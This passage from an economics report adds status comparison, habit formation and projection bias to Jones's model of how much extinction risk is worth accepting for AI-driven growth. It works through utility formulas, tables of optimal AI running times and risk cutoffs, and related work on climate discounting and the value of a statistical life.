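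Both this theory and Bosworth and Snower's predict that people in richer societies will divide into smaller groups, but they disagree about whether that is good. In this theory, people escape a contest they were losing, while in Bosworth and Snower's they lose the people they used to cooperate with. Both may happen at once, and neither model has been tested against what people in fragmented societies report about their lives.

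Other writers argue that the desire for status could also keep people employed. In one thought experiment, a machine that is free to everyone can make any object on request. Nobody could show off with expensive shoes, because anyone could copy them. But human time would still be scarce, so people who wanted status would pay for things made by hand, which would create jobs. Handmade furniture and dresses already sell as luxuries, although machines make cheaper versions.

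Demand for human-made goods eases the worry that AI will leave people without work, but it does less to show that growth makes people better off. The workers' wages are a real gain, but a handmade table bought for status lowers the standing of people who don't have one, just as an expensive car does. This demand also depends on buyers being able to tell human work from machine work, and some shirtmakers already blur the difference by selling machine-made shirts with embroidered initials.

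### New products

The 55-fold example assumes that people soon get enough of ordinary goods, and new kinds of products could prevent that. The economist Philip Trammell makes this argument in a talk, *New Products and Long Term Welfare*. He imagines a society whose only consumer good is the horse. Economists there would find that each additional horse adds less benefit and that the total benefit has a ceiling. Yet a middle-class American today probably lives better than a middle-class person in that society could with any number of horses.

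In Trammell's model, utility is the sum of the benefits from each product, and each product's benefit has its own ceiling. With L products and curvature γ, the overall ceiling is L/(γ − 1), so doubling the number of sufficiently different products doubles it. Products that only replace old ones, like a bigger loaf of bread, don't change it.

He sets positional goods aside by comparing people of equal rank in the two societies, so his argument doesn't depend on anyone getting ahead. The argument weakens the case that growth must end in a contest for status, because people who keep getting useful new things have less reason to spend everything on exclusive ones. People still compare new products, though, and a phone that impresses one year may embarrass its owner a few years later. How much the argument matters for AI depends on whether AI produces new kinds of things or mostly larger quantities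 of existing ones.

### Medicine and longer lives

Comparison with others reduces the benefits of medical progress less than those of any other kind of growth. Health and safety were among the items people compared least in the Solnick and Hemenway survey, and an extra ten years of life are worth having even if everyone else gets them. Most people want their friends and family to live longer too, so other people's longer lives can add to the benefit. Factories can also make more medicines, whereas the supply of houses with a view is limited.

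The difference in how much people compare consumption and life expectancy matters a great deal in Jones's model, where longer lives justify most of the acceptable risk at γ = 2 if AI halves the death rate. Discounting both equally for comparison would miss this difference.

Some medical advances would be positional, however. Attractiveness and intelligence were the most compared items at Harvard, and children's IQ was nearly the most compared in Germany. If everyone had cosmetic surgery, their ranking by attractiveness would change little. A treatment that raised every child's IQ by ten points wouldn't help any child get ahead of their classmates, although a more intelligent population might invent things that benefit everyone.

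Longer lives could also make Hirsch's scarce goods harder to get, because people would keep their seaside houses and senior jobs for longer. The young would have to wait longer for these goods, but they would also have more years to enjoy them.

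## Relative consumption inside the growth-versus-extinction calculation

For people in Jones's model to compare themselves with others, their utility must depend on average consumption as well as their own. Economists don't seem to have published a model of growth and extinction that includes this. In the nearest recent work, *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept for the faster growth that could follow if AI took over economic decisions, but their utility function includes only humanity's consumption. The calculations below are therefore original to this report, and they keep Jones's assumptions wherever possible.

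### One extra term

With log utility, the simplest change is to subtract a term for average consumption, c̄:

u = ū + log c − α log c̄

This is the ratio version of utility, since log c − α log c̄ equals log(c/c̄^α). If one person's consumption rises by 10 percent and nobody else's does, that person gains log 1.1, or about 0.095. If everyone's rises by 10 percent, each person gains only (1 − α) times as much, because c̄ rises too. With α = 0.4, that is 0.057.

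Jones assumes that everyone consumes the same amount, so c always equals c̄ and utility becomes

u = ū + (1 − α) log c

The value of a life-year, v, also changes, because it depends on how much utility people lose when they give up a little consumption. Someone who gives up 1 percent of their consumption alone loses about 0.01 units of utility. If everyone gives up 1 percent together, each loses only 0.01 × (1 − α), because nobody falls behind. So there are two values of a life-year:

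private v = u

social v = u / (1 − α) = private v / (1 − α)

Suppose that utility today is 6 and α is 0.4. A person who paid for safety while no one else did would value a year of life at 6 years of consumption. If everyone paid, the same person would value it at 10 years, because giving up consumption would hurt less while life would be as good as before.

### When to start the AI

In Jones's static model, one more year of AI costs a probability δ of losing u. It raises everyone's consumption by g percent, which is now worth g(1 − α) to each person. Running it for longer is worthwhile as long as

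δu < g(1 − α)

Dividing both sides by δ(1 − α) gives Jones's rule again, with the social value of a life-year in place of v: keep going until social v reaches g/δ. It is worth starting only if today's social value is below g/δ, which means

α < 1 − δv/g

where v is the private value today. With 10 percent growth, a 1 percent yearly risk and a private v of 6, the limit is 1 − 0.06/0.10 = 0.4. If α is 0.4 or more, the AI should never run.

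This rule holds for any curvature of utility, not just log, because people lose the share α of the gain from the first year of growth when everyone moves up together. Only today's α matters for the decision to start. If concern for position grows as people get richer, the AI should be stopped earlier, but the condition for starting it stays the same.

With log utility, the best running time in years, T, has an exact formula:

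T = 1/δ − v / (g(1 − α))

For these numbers, that is 100 − 60/(1 − α) years.

| α | Social v today | Years of AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 25 | 12.2 | 22% |
| 0.3 | 8.6 | 14 | 4.2 | 13% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 10.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 24 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first row reproduces Jones's result. Readers can check the other rows by multiplying the chance of survival by the survivors' utility to get expected utility. With α = 0.2, expected utility is 6.222 if the AI runs for 20 years, 6.230 for 25 years and 6.223 for 30, so 25 years is the best of the three. With α = 0.4, running the AI for 10 years gives 5.97, less than the 6 that people have without it.

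The limit of 0.4 falls in the middle of the evidence on α. Of the three values that seem reasonable (0.2, 0.45 and 0.75), only the lowest justifies using the AI. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner also cite Wendner and Goulder, who argued for a value between 0.2 and 0.4. As α rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the best policy changes from running the AI for 25 years to never switching it on.

Comparison also reduces the gain from running the AI. Without comparison, the 40-year plan raises expected utility by 12 percent. With α = 0.2 the best plan raises it by 4 percent, and with α = 0.3 by 1 percent. If α were 0.3 and a planner ignored comparison and ran the AI for 40 years, expected utility would be 5.90, less than if the AI had never run.

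The result depends as much on the other inputs as on α. If a life-year is worth 4.5 years of consumption, as Jones's newer numbers imply, the limit on α rises to 0.55, and an α of 0.45 would justify 18 years of AI, with a total extinction risk of 17 percent. Faster growth also raises the limit. Growiec and Prettner think growth in a fully automated economy could approach the historical pace of improvement in computing hardware, which they put at 20 to 30 percent a year. With a 1 percent yearly risk, the limit is 0.7 at 20 percent growth. At 30 percent growth it is 0.8, so even an α of 0.75 would justify starting.

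### Utility with a ceiling

When the curvature, γ, is above 1, utility has a ceiling, and comparison can enter the formula in more than one way. In the ratio form, people care about c/c̄^α:

u = ū + (c/c̄^α)^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, a private v of 6 requires ū = 7, as in Jones's model. When everyone consumes the same amount, utility is

u = 7 − 1/c^(1−α)

Comparison with others makes utility rise more slowly towards its upper limit but doesn't change that limit. Doubling everyone's consumption adds 0.5 units of utility if α is 0, and 0.34 if α is 0.4. A 55-fold rise adds 0.98 and 0.91 respectively, and unlimited consumption adds 1 in both cases.

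This happens because society's curvature is lower than each person's. For someone who gets richer alone, the curvature is γ. When everyone gets richer together, the value of extra consumption falls more slowly, with a curvature of

γ − α(γ − 1)

which is 1.6 if γ is 2 and α is 0.4. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner draw the same distinction in their work on climate policy. What they call the social coefficient of relative risk aversion describes how cautious a person would be when choosing a gamble on behalf of the whole population, rather than for themselves alone. That is the kind of gamble involved here.

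In the difference form, people care about the gap c − αc̄:

u = ū + (c − αc̄)^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

With an exponent of γ = 2 and α = 0.4, today's gap is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The working goes as follows:

- One more unit of consumption for one person alone is worth 1/0.6², or 2.78 units of utility.
- A private v of 6 therefore means that utility today is 6 × 2.78, or 16.67.
- Unlimited consumption for everyone would add 1/0.6, or 1.67, which puts the ceiling at 18.33.

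The general gain is now smaller relative to current utility. Unlimited consumption would raise utility by a tenth here, compared with a sixth in the ratio form.

The table gives the best running time in each form, assuming 10 percent growth, a 1 percent yearly extinction risk, γ = 2 and a private v of 6.

| α | Ratio form: years of AI | Ratio form: chance of extinction | Difference form: years of AI | Difference form: chance of extinction |
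|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 3% | 2.6 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2% | 1.4 | 1% |
| 0.4 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both forms stop at the same α, as the general rule requires. The change matters less than with log utility, because with γ = 2 the AI would have run for only a few years anyway. Most of the large effect in the log case comes from cutting short a 40-year boom that would not be optimal under more risk-averse utility functions.

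### A single large gamble

The static model compares one year of growth with one year of risk. We can also ask how much one-time risk would be worth taking for a very large, immediate rise in consumption. For simplicity, we assume that consumption would stay at today's level without the AI.

Unlimited consumption is the extreme case. In the ratio form with γ = 2, people have a utility of 6 now and would have 7 if the gamble succeeded. The extinction cutoff, δ*, is the risk at which they are indifferent:

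(1 − δ*) × 7 = 6

so δ* is 1/7, or about 14 percent, for any α below 1. In the difference form with α = 0.4, the cutoff is 1.67/18.33, or 1/11, which is about 9 percent.

In the ratio form, α can rule out a single year of growth without changing the cutoff for unlimited growth, because comparison makes early growth less valuable and leaves more of the gain for later. When α rises from 0 to 0.4, the cutoff for a one-off doubling of consumption falls from 7.7 to 5.4 percent, while the cutoff for a 55-fold rise falls only from 14.1 to 13.2 percent.

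With log utility, the cutoff for unlimited consumption stays at 100 percent for any α below 1, because (1 − α) log c has no upper limit. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing even without comparison. But comparison lowers the cutoff considerably for finite gains. A 55-fold rise in consumption justifies a one-time extinction risk of up to 40 percent if α is 0, 27 percent if it is 0.45 and 14 percent if it is 0.75.

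### Whose curvature is 2

The cutoff of 1/11 depends on whether γ = 2 refers to the exponent or to a person's own curvature. The two are equal in the ratio form, but in the difference form a person's own curvature is the exponent divided by 1 − α. With an exponent of 2 and α = 0.4, someone choosing a private gamble would behave as if their curvature were 3.3. A curvature of 2 would require an exponent of 1.2.

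Jones's published formula shows what difference this makes. If there is no growth without AI, his cutoff for unlimited consumption is

δ* = 1 / (1 + (γ − 1)v)

The same formula works when people compare their consumption with that of others, if γ and v both take their social values. The first row of the table is Jones's case, where α is 0 and v is 6. In the other rows α is 0.4 and the private v is 6, so the social v is 10.

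| Form | Social curvature | Cutoff for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison (v = 6) | 2 | 1/7 (14%) |
| Ratio form, own curvature 2 | 1.6 | 1/7 (14%) |
| Difference form, exponent 2 | 2 | 1/11 (9%) |
| Difference form, own curvature 2 | 1.2 | 1/3 (33%) |

Comparison raises the social value of life, which makes extinction a bigger loss, but it can also lower the social curvature, which makes great wealth more valuable. These effects move the cutoff in opposite directions, and in the ratio form they cancel exactly. In the difference form, the cutoff can either fall by a third or more than double, depending on which curvature stays at 2.

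Whether to set private or social curvature to 2 depends on how the number was estimated. Choices about insurance or investments show private curvature, because the person's own consumption is at risk while other people's stays roughly the same. When a whole country saves, everyone's consumption grows together. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner show that, if α is constant, private and social discount rates are equal and both depend on the social curvature. An estimate based on how a country's saving responds to interest rates should therefore be closer to the social figure. Jones assumes γ = 2 in his calculation and does not estimate it in either way.

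The evidence doesn't show which form is right either. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner use a broader formula that includes both as special cases. They know of no estimates of its additional parameter, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people trade their own consumption against other people's. In their climate example, the choice of form changes the discount rate considerably. With 2 percent growth, a curvature of 2 and 2 percent impatience, the usual discount rate is 6 percent a year. If α is 0.5, it falls to 5 percent in the ratio form and 4 percent in the difference form.

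### If the economy would grow anyway

Jones's second model is more realistic, because living standards grow by 2 percent a year without the AI and 10 percent with it. The planner discounts the future at an effective rate of 2 percent, the sum of 1 percent for impatience net of births and 1 percent for mortality.

With log utility, adding comparison takes little work. Growth at rate g adds, on average over the discounted future, g/0.02 to the logarithm of consumption. That is 1 at 2 percent growth and 5 at 10 percent. Average utility is therefore 6 + (1 − α) without the AI and 6 + 5(1 − α) with it, and the cutoff is

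δ* = 1 − (6 + (1 − α)) / (6 + 5(1 − α))

The same steps with γ = 2 give the other two columns of the table. The difference form here has an exponent of 2, and the private value is v = 6 throughout.

| α | Log utility | γ = 2, ratio form | γ = 2, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 5.2% | 4.0% |
| 0.45 | 25% | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| 0.75 | 14% | 5.4% | 1.3% |

With α = 0, the results match Jones's except for a small gap in the log column, where he uses γ = 1.01 instead of exactly 1 and gets 35 percent.

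In the ratio form, comparison slightly raises the acceptable risk, because ordinary growth also brings people towards the ceiling more slowly, so they have more to gain from an AI that gets them there quickly. In the difference form, comparison lowers it, and at α = 0.45 the cutoff is half of Jones's. Nobody knows which form is closer to the truth, so we can't conclude that comparison makes people more cautious about AI.

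The log column falls steadily but never reaches zero for any α below 1, whereas in the static model an α of 0.4 ruled out the AI completely. The static model assumes a 1 percent risk for every year of growth, so the AI is not worth using if that risk is too high for the yearly gain. In the second model the risk comes only once, so even a small gain is worth some risk.

Longer lives affect the cutoff much more than α does. Suppose the AI also halves the death rate and people don't compare how long they live, which the evidence on positional goods makes plausible. With log utility, the cutoff is 59 percent if α is 0 and 49 percent if α is 0.45. With γ = 2, the same increase in α moves the cutoff from 29 percent to 30 percent in the ratio form and to 27 percent in the difference form. With log utility and an α of 1, the extra consumption would be worth nothing, but a halved death rate would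 still justify a one-time risk of up to 25 percent. If an argument for taking the risk rests mainly on longer lives, it therefore holds at almost any level of concern for relative consumption.

### What payments for safety measure

The results above assume that the 6 in Jones's calculation is a private value. If it is a social value, the log results do not change.

To see why, suppose that everyone together would give up 6 years of consumption for a year of life. With log utility, social v is ū/(1 − α) today, so ū must be 6(1 − α). Utility then becomes

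u = 6(1 − α) + (1 − α) log c = (1 − α)(6 + log c)

The factor 1 − α multiplies everything, including what people would lose by dying, so it does not change any decision. Whether α is 0.1 or 0.9, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, with a 33 percent chance of extinction. Comparison with others reduces the value of growth, but on this reading it also reduces the value of life implied by the evidence by the same proportion.

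Frank and Sunstein (2001), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position*, argue that the payments behind the $10 million figure are private. Government agencies rely mainly on studies of how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, and each worker in those studies gives up income for safety while the others keep theirs.

Frank and Sunstein illustrate the problem with two workers who each choose between a safe job at $300 a week and a risky one at $350. Each values safety at $100 a week. Earning more than the other adds $100 of satisfaction, and earning less subtracts $100. If one takes the safe job, the other gets $400 worth of satisfaction from the safe job and $450 from the risky one. If one takes the risky job, those values fall to $300 and $350. So both take the risky job and get $350 each, although each would have had $400 if both had taken the safe job. An economist who watched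 them would conclude that they valued safety at less than $50 a week.

If the figure is private, the tables above apply. With an α of 0.45, a person who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death if no one else paid would pay about $182 if everyone else paid too.

The social reading has some support. Governments use the $10 million figure to set rules that everyone pays for, and an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) describes Jones as asking what "we as a society" would pay to avoid a 1 percent chance of one person dying. But if the figure comes from the choices of individual workers, it measures private preferences, even when governments use it for collective decisions. In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones expresses the same figure as $100,000 per person to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which could describe one person paying alone or a whole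 country paying together.

When utility has a ceiling, comparison can justify taking more risk under the social reading. In the ratio form with γ = 2 and α = 0.4, the optimal time to run the AI in the static model rises from Jones's 4.5 years to 7, and the highest extinction risk worth accepting for unlimited consumption rises from 14 to 22 percent. Social v is assumed to be 6, so comparison affects these results only by lowering social curvature. In the difference form with an exponent of 2, comparison doesn't lower social curvature, so all of Jones's results stay the same.

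The numbers also depend on using what people pay for safety to value a life, which Growiec and Prettner don't do. They set utility to zero at the consumption needed to survive, so how far people are above that level determines how much a life is worth. Adding comparison to their log case, with a person's own consumption and average consumption both measured as multiples of the survival level, would give u = (1 − α) log c. The factor 1 − α would cancel, as it does on the social reading.

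They also point out that people's choices about risks to their own lives may be a poor guide to valuing extinction risk. A person who dies may leave children and a society that carries on, so humanity as a whole may be less willing to gamble than its members are individually. That would raise the social value of survival for any value of α.

The true value could also lie between the two readings, for instance if some of the evidence comes from surveys that ask people to value safety measures everyone would pay for. With an α of 0.45, social v could be anywhere from 6 to 10.9. In the log case, each extra unit of social v shortens the time the AI should run by ten years, so at a value of 8 it should run for 20 years, with an 18 percent chance of extinction, and at any value above 10 it should not be started.

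## Habits and delayed comparison

The calculations so far assume that people compare their consumption with what others have at the same moment. In practice, the comparison takes time. A family may only start to mind its old kitchen a year or two after the neighbours replace theirs. People also judge what they have by what they used to have. These delays affect both how much a boom is worth and how much ending it would hurt.

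### Own past and other people's past

Economists model these delays with a reference level, x, which is the consumption that people are used to. In own-habit models, x depends on a person's own past consumption. In models of "catching up with the Joneses", it depends on what other people consumed in the past. Abel (1990), in *Asset Prices Under Habit Formation and Catching Up with the Joneses*, covered both cases with one formula, which also includes ordinary utility. Its usual form is

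u = (c / x^h)^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

This is the ratio form with x in place of today's average consumption and h in place of α. If h is 0, the past doesn't matter.

Campbell and Cochrane (1999), in *By Force of Habit*, use the difference form, in which utility depends on c − x. Their reference level, x, slowly follows everyone's past consumption. They wanted to explain why investors demand such high returns on shares, and they note that habits also fit people's reports that wellbeing depends more on recent changes in consumption than on its level.

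*Comparison Utility in a Growth Model* (Carroll, Overland and Weil, 1997) examines economies in which people compare their consumption with either their own past consumption or other people's. In the model, a country suddenly loses part of its capital. With ordinary utility, saving and growth stay the same. With either kind of comparison, both fall for a while, presumably because people try to keep living as they are used to. They fall less when people compare themselves with others, but the faster growth leaves people worse off than in the own-habit economy, because nobody takes into account that their own consumption raises the standard for everyone else.

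### A ten-year boom

The simplest example uses log utility and a delay of one year:

u = ū + log c(t) − h log c(t−1)

If everyone's consumption grows at a steady rate g, last year's consumption was lower by g in log terms, and the formula becomes

u = ū + (1 − h) log c(t) + hg

People get the gain in the last term only while consumption is growing. The lasting gain is (1 − h) log c.

Suppose h is 0.4 and everyone's consumption grows by 10 percent a year, in log terms, for ten years, then stays level at 2.7 times its starting value. The table shows the gain in utility compared with the year before the boom, when consumption was steady.

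| Year | No comparison | Immediate comparison (α = 0.4) | One-year delay (h = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 11 onwards | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

At first the boom feels as good as it would if people made no comparisons, but within a few years it is worth little more than it is with immediate comparison. The lift grows with the length of the delay, from only 0.04 with a one-year delay to 0.20 if people take five years to catch up with a new standard of living.

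The table applies to both kinds of reference level, because when everyone's consumption grows together, each person's past consumption is the same as everyone else's. The two kinds differ when one person's consumption changes alone, as when a worker accepts lower pay for a safer job.

### What workers foresee

Jones's figure of 6 for the value of a life-year comes mainly from choices between pay and safety. Suppose a worker with steady consumption permanently gives up 1 percent of it for a safer job. If h is 0.4 and the worker's reference level is their own past consumption, they lose 0.010 units of utility in the first year. After that they are used to living on less, and the loss shrinks to 0.006 a year. A worker who foresees this will accept a larger pay cut for safety, so the measured 6 already reflects this adjustment.

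If everyone gives up 1 percent, each person also loses 0.006 a year in the long run, because a person's own habits don't depend on what others do. So private and social v are equal. With log utility, steady consumption and a v of 6 today, utility is (1 − h)(6 + log c). The factor 1 − h cancels, as 1 − α does when v is a social value, so Jones's answer of 40 years of AI doesn't change.

Workers may not foresee that they will adapt, however. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. In one experiment they cite, office workers chose a snack to eat a week later, right after lunch. Of those who chose while full, 26 percent picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 42 percent of those who chose while hungry. In their model,

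predicted utility = (1 − b) × true future utility + b × utility if tastes stayed as they are now

where b runs from 0 (no bias) to 1 (no adaptation foreseen at all).

Economists don't seem to have applied this model to the value of life, so the step from it to Jones's number is new here. A worker with bias b expects a permanent 1 percent cut to cause a yearly loss of 0.01 × (1 − h(1 − b)), but the actual loss is 0.01 × (1 − h). Workers overestimate how much they will miss the money, so they pay too little for safety, and the measured v is too low. The table corrects a measured v of 6 for this error, with h = 0.4. It ignores impatience, and the last column uses Jones's log case with 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk.

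| Reference level | Yearly loss one person expects | Yearly loss if everyone pays | Corrected v | Years of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own past, foreseen | 0.006 | 0.006 | 6 | 40 |
| Own past, half foreseen | 0.008 | 0.006 | 8 | 20 |
| Own past, not foreseen | 0.010 | 0.006 | 10 | 0 |
| Other people's past | 0.010 | 0.006 | 10 | 0 |

Unforeseen adaptation thus has the same effect on the calculation as comparison with others, even if nobody cares what their neighbours have. The correction depends on both b and h, and neither is well measured. A 1988 review by Muellbauer, cited by Loewenstein and colleagues, concluded that the evidence seemed to favour habits that people don't foresee. The evidence on h is mixed, since German workers seemed to lose most of the benefit of a raise within four years, while Swedish lottery winners kept the benefit of their winnings.

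Projection bias affects predictions about illness as well as money. In a study that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, people who weren't ill rated life on kidney dialysis at 0.39 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), while dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. People may therefore pay too much to avoid injury or disease. This error can't offset the one about money when the risk is fatal, because someone who dies can't adapt.

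When the reference level is other people's past consumption, the correction is needed even if everyone has perfect foresight. A worker who takes a pay cut alone keeps comparing themselves with colleagues who didn't, so the loss stays at 0.010 a year. If everyone takes the cut, the reference level also falls, after a delay. Impatient people value this later relief less, so the correction is smaller for them. If the delay is ten years and people discount the future at 2 percent a year, as in Jones's second model, social v is 8.9 instead of 10. The AI should then run for about 11 years, with a 10 percent chance of extinction, instead of never starting. Delayed comparison therefore makes the discount rate matter, although it dropped out of Jones's first model.

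The delay matters less in Jones's second model, where the risk comes only once and growth rises permanently from 2 to 10 percent. With log utility and a comparison strength of 0.45, a ten-year delay raises the extinction cutoff from 25 to 28 percent.

### Stopping a boom

Habits can also make slowing AI more harmful. In the ten-year boom above, utility falls from 0.64 to 0.60 when growth stops, although nobody consumes less than before. Without habits, utility would stop rising but not fall. With a five-year delay, the loss totals 0.20 over five years, which is as bad as losing 18 percent of one's own consumption while others keep theirs.

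With this formula, the fall is not a reason to keep the AI running. One more year of growth adds the same amount of utility whether or not people are used to growth, and stopping a year later only postpones the fall.

A pause in growth does more harm in the difference form. Suppose that people care about the logarithm of their surplus, which is their consumption minus 90 percent of last year's. The surplus is 10 percent of consumption with no growth, 12 percent at 2 percent growth and 18 percent at 10 percent growth. Ending 2 percent growth would therefore cut the surplus by 15 percent, while ending 10 percent growth would cut it by 45 percent and make an extra dollar worth 1.8 times as much to each person. A gradual slowdown also hurts less than a sudden stop. Two years of 5 percent growth leave people better off over those years than one year of 10 percent followed by one of zero, although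 consumption ends up almost the same.

Campbell and Cochrane's model has an even smaller surplus. The reference level is normally only about 5 percent below consumption, so a sudden 1 percent fall in consumption removes about a fifth of the surplus. This is how they explain why people fear recessions so much, even though a recession reduces consumption by little compared with what a few years of growth add. A person's curvature is about 35 in normal times, which implies extreme caution about short-run losses. Over the long run, the reference level rises in proportion to consumption, and the curvature that matters for lasting growth is only 2. The same people would thus value a long boom much as Jones's formula implies at γ = 2, but would suffer badly if it ended in a slump.

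These figures are weak evidence about wellbeing, because Campbell and Cochrane chose them to match share prices and interest rates. They point out that prices may not even show whether people compare their consumption with their own past consumption or with other people's. If people compare it with their own past, extra consumption today is worth less to them because it raises the standard for later. If this reduces its value by the same proportion every year, share prices are the same as they would be if people compared themselves with others. But whether v needs a correction depends on which comparison people make.

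Projection bias could make a planned stop hard to carry out. Loewenstein and colleagues show that, under a plausible assumption about utility, a person who is getting used to higher consumption will spend more than they had planned. They prove this for three periods and conjecture that it holds for more. As the person's standard rises, extra income also becomes more valuable to them than they had expected, so they may decide to work longer before retiring. Their model describes one person's spending, but a government that planned to run an AI for four and a half years could face a similar problem. By the end, voters might want further growth much more than anyone had expected.

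A survey from climate economics suggests that people mind slower growth less than these models imply. In *Positional goods, climate change and the social returns to investment*, Davis and Skott (2011) asked 496 students at the University of Massachusetts what they would give up to prevent the extinction of endangered animal species. The average answer was equivalent to 4.5 percent of income in the group asked about giving up part of their own income, 5.7 percent in the group asked about an equal percentage cut for everyone, and 10.8 percent in the group asked about slower growth in everyone's income.

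Concern for relative income would produce the difference between the first two groups, though Davis and Skott note that a concern for fairness could also explain it. The large figure for slower growth is less certain. Converting it into a share of income requires an assumption about discounting, the answer options in that version ran somewhat higher, and a loss of 0.3 percentage points of growth may sound small. The students were also only imagining slower growth, and if people underestimate how used to growth they will become, they will underestimate how much they would miss it.

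### Three discount rates

Climate economists have done the most detailed work on what relative consumption means for long-term policy. Most of the harm from climate change lies far in the future, so the case for preventing it depends heavily on the discount rate, which determines how much less a dollar of consumption counts for each year it is delayed.

Johansson-Stenman and Sterner distinguish three discount rates. The first is the Ramsey rate, which climate economists normally use and which goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey:

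Ramsey rate = ρ + γg

Here ρ is impatience, γ is the curvature of a person's utility in their own consumption, and g is the growth rate of consumption. People discount future consumption because they are impatient and because they expect to be richer and need it less. The formula does not account for everyone else becoming richer too.

The private discount rate is the rate at which one person would trade consumption today for consumption later, knowing that others' consumption will grow in the meantime. It is usually lower than the Ramsey rate, because extra money is more useful to a person when others consume more.

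The social rate is the rate at which everyone together would make the same trade. With the general formula that Johansson-Stenman and Sterner use in their examples, it works out as

social rate = ρ + [(1 − α)γ + αω] g

where ω is 1 in the ratio form and 0 in the difference form. The expression in square brackets is the social curvature.

They apply the formula to two sets of assumptions from the climate debate. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used an impatience of 0.1 percent, a curvature of 1 and growth of 1.3 percent. The economist Martin Weitzman discussed the case used above, in which all three numbers are 2.

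| Assumptions | Ramsey rate | Social rate, ratio form, α = 0.5 | Social rate, difference form, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.75% |
| Weitzman | 6% | 5% | 4% |

With Weitzman's numbers, preventing $1 million of damage a century from now is worth about $2,500 today at the Ramsey rate, $6,700 in the ratio form and $18,300 in the difference form. With Stern's numbers, the ratio form gives the same value as the Ramsey rate, because under his logarithmic utility other people's consumption doesn't affect the value of an extra dollar.

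The private and social rates differ only when α changes. If concern for position, α, grows as people get richer, the social rate is higher, because more of each future gain goes into competition for position, from which people gain nothing on average. The gap is the growth rate times the rise in α per log unit of consumption, divided by 1 − α. For example, if α is 0.45 and rises by 0.1 for each log unit, the gap is 0.4 percentage points at 2 percent growth and 1.8 points at 10 percent growth. An AI-driven boom would therefore make it much more important to know whether α rises with income.

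### Investing in factories or in the climate

Davis and Skott apply relative consumption to the question of how high a return society should demand from spending to reduce climate change. The economist William Nordhaus argued that this return should match the return on other investments, since otherwise future generations would be better off with more factories and a warmer climate. Davis and Skott object that the market return overstates what society gains from factories.

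In their example, $1 invested at a private return of 6 percent a year grows to about $20 after 50 years. The investment also causes climate damage worth about $8, which reduces the return to 5 percent. If half the benefit of the $20 comes from having more than others, only $10 counts when everyone invests. The damage still counts in full, because people don't compare their climate with other people's. That leaves about $2, a return of only 1.5 percent a year. Spending on the climate is therefore worthwhile at any return above 1.5 percent, which is close to the rate Stern used.

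This result requires one good that people compare and another that they don't. If consumption were the only good, comparison would reduce the benefits of present and future consumption by the same proportion, so people would already be saving the right amount. For the same reason, Davis and Skott argue, how much people care about position can't be inferred from observed saving, because an economy can look exactly the same whether they care a great deal or not at all.

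Habits can work against this effect. Wendner (2000), in *Environmental Externalities and Consumer's Frames of Reference*, studies a government that sets environmental taxes correctly except that it ignores status. People then generally consume too much, and the environment suffers. Adding habits to the model generally reduces both the overconsumption and the environmental harm. This is likely because people who foresee their own habits consume less today to avoid getting used to a standard of living they would have to keep up. If so, habits help only to the extent that people foresee them.

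### From climate change to extinction

Jones's problem has the same structure as the climate problem. Survival, like the climate, is a benefit that people mostly don't value by comparison with others, so an estimate that ignores comparison overstates the value of growth relative to survival. In both problems, α is also hard to learn from market behaviour. For example, data on saving could support Jones's curvature of 2 without showing whether people value a shared boom as much as a private one.

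The lower discount rates don't apply directly to extinction. They measure how much a small gain in future consumption is worth today if the economy grows as expected. Extinction ends that future rather than reducing consumption within it, so the loss depends on the whole value of life, which comes from ū as well as from consumption. Jones's planner discounts future utility at 2 percent a year. Comparison affects his results through the utility function and doesn't change that rate, so lowering the rate as well would count the same effect twice.

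Comparison can push climate policy and AI policy in opposite directions. In the ratio form with γ = 2, it lowers social curvature. Lower curvature makes it more important to protect future generations from climate damage, which supports caution. But it also makes the wealth from an AI boom more valuable, which weakens the case for caution about AI. The slightly higher cutoffs in Jones's second model reflect this effect.

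## Whether concern for status lowers the value of survival

The analysis so far has treated comparison with others as reducing what people gain from growth but not what they would lose by dying. Whether that is right depends on how to read the evidence on the value of life. Jones's figure comes mainly from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs. If concern for status affects those choices, the figure could be too low or too high, and economists have argued about the direction of the error since 2000.

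### From $4 million to $7 million

American regulators measure the benefit of safety rules with the value of a statistical life, which is what a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 1,000 workers each give up $1,000 a year in pay for a job that lowers their yearly risk of dying by one in a thousand, they prevent one death a year on average, and the value is the $1 million they give up together. In the 1990s, federal agencies used figures between $1.5 million and $5.8 million.

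Frank and Sunstein took $4 million as the typical figure and argued that it should be between $4.7 million and $7 million. The increase corrects for the problem in their example of the two workers, each of whom would pay more for safety if the other did too.

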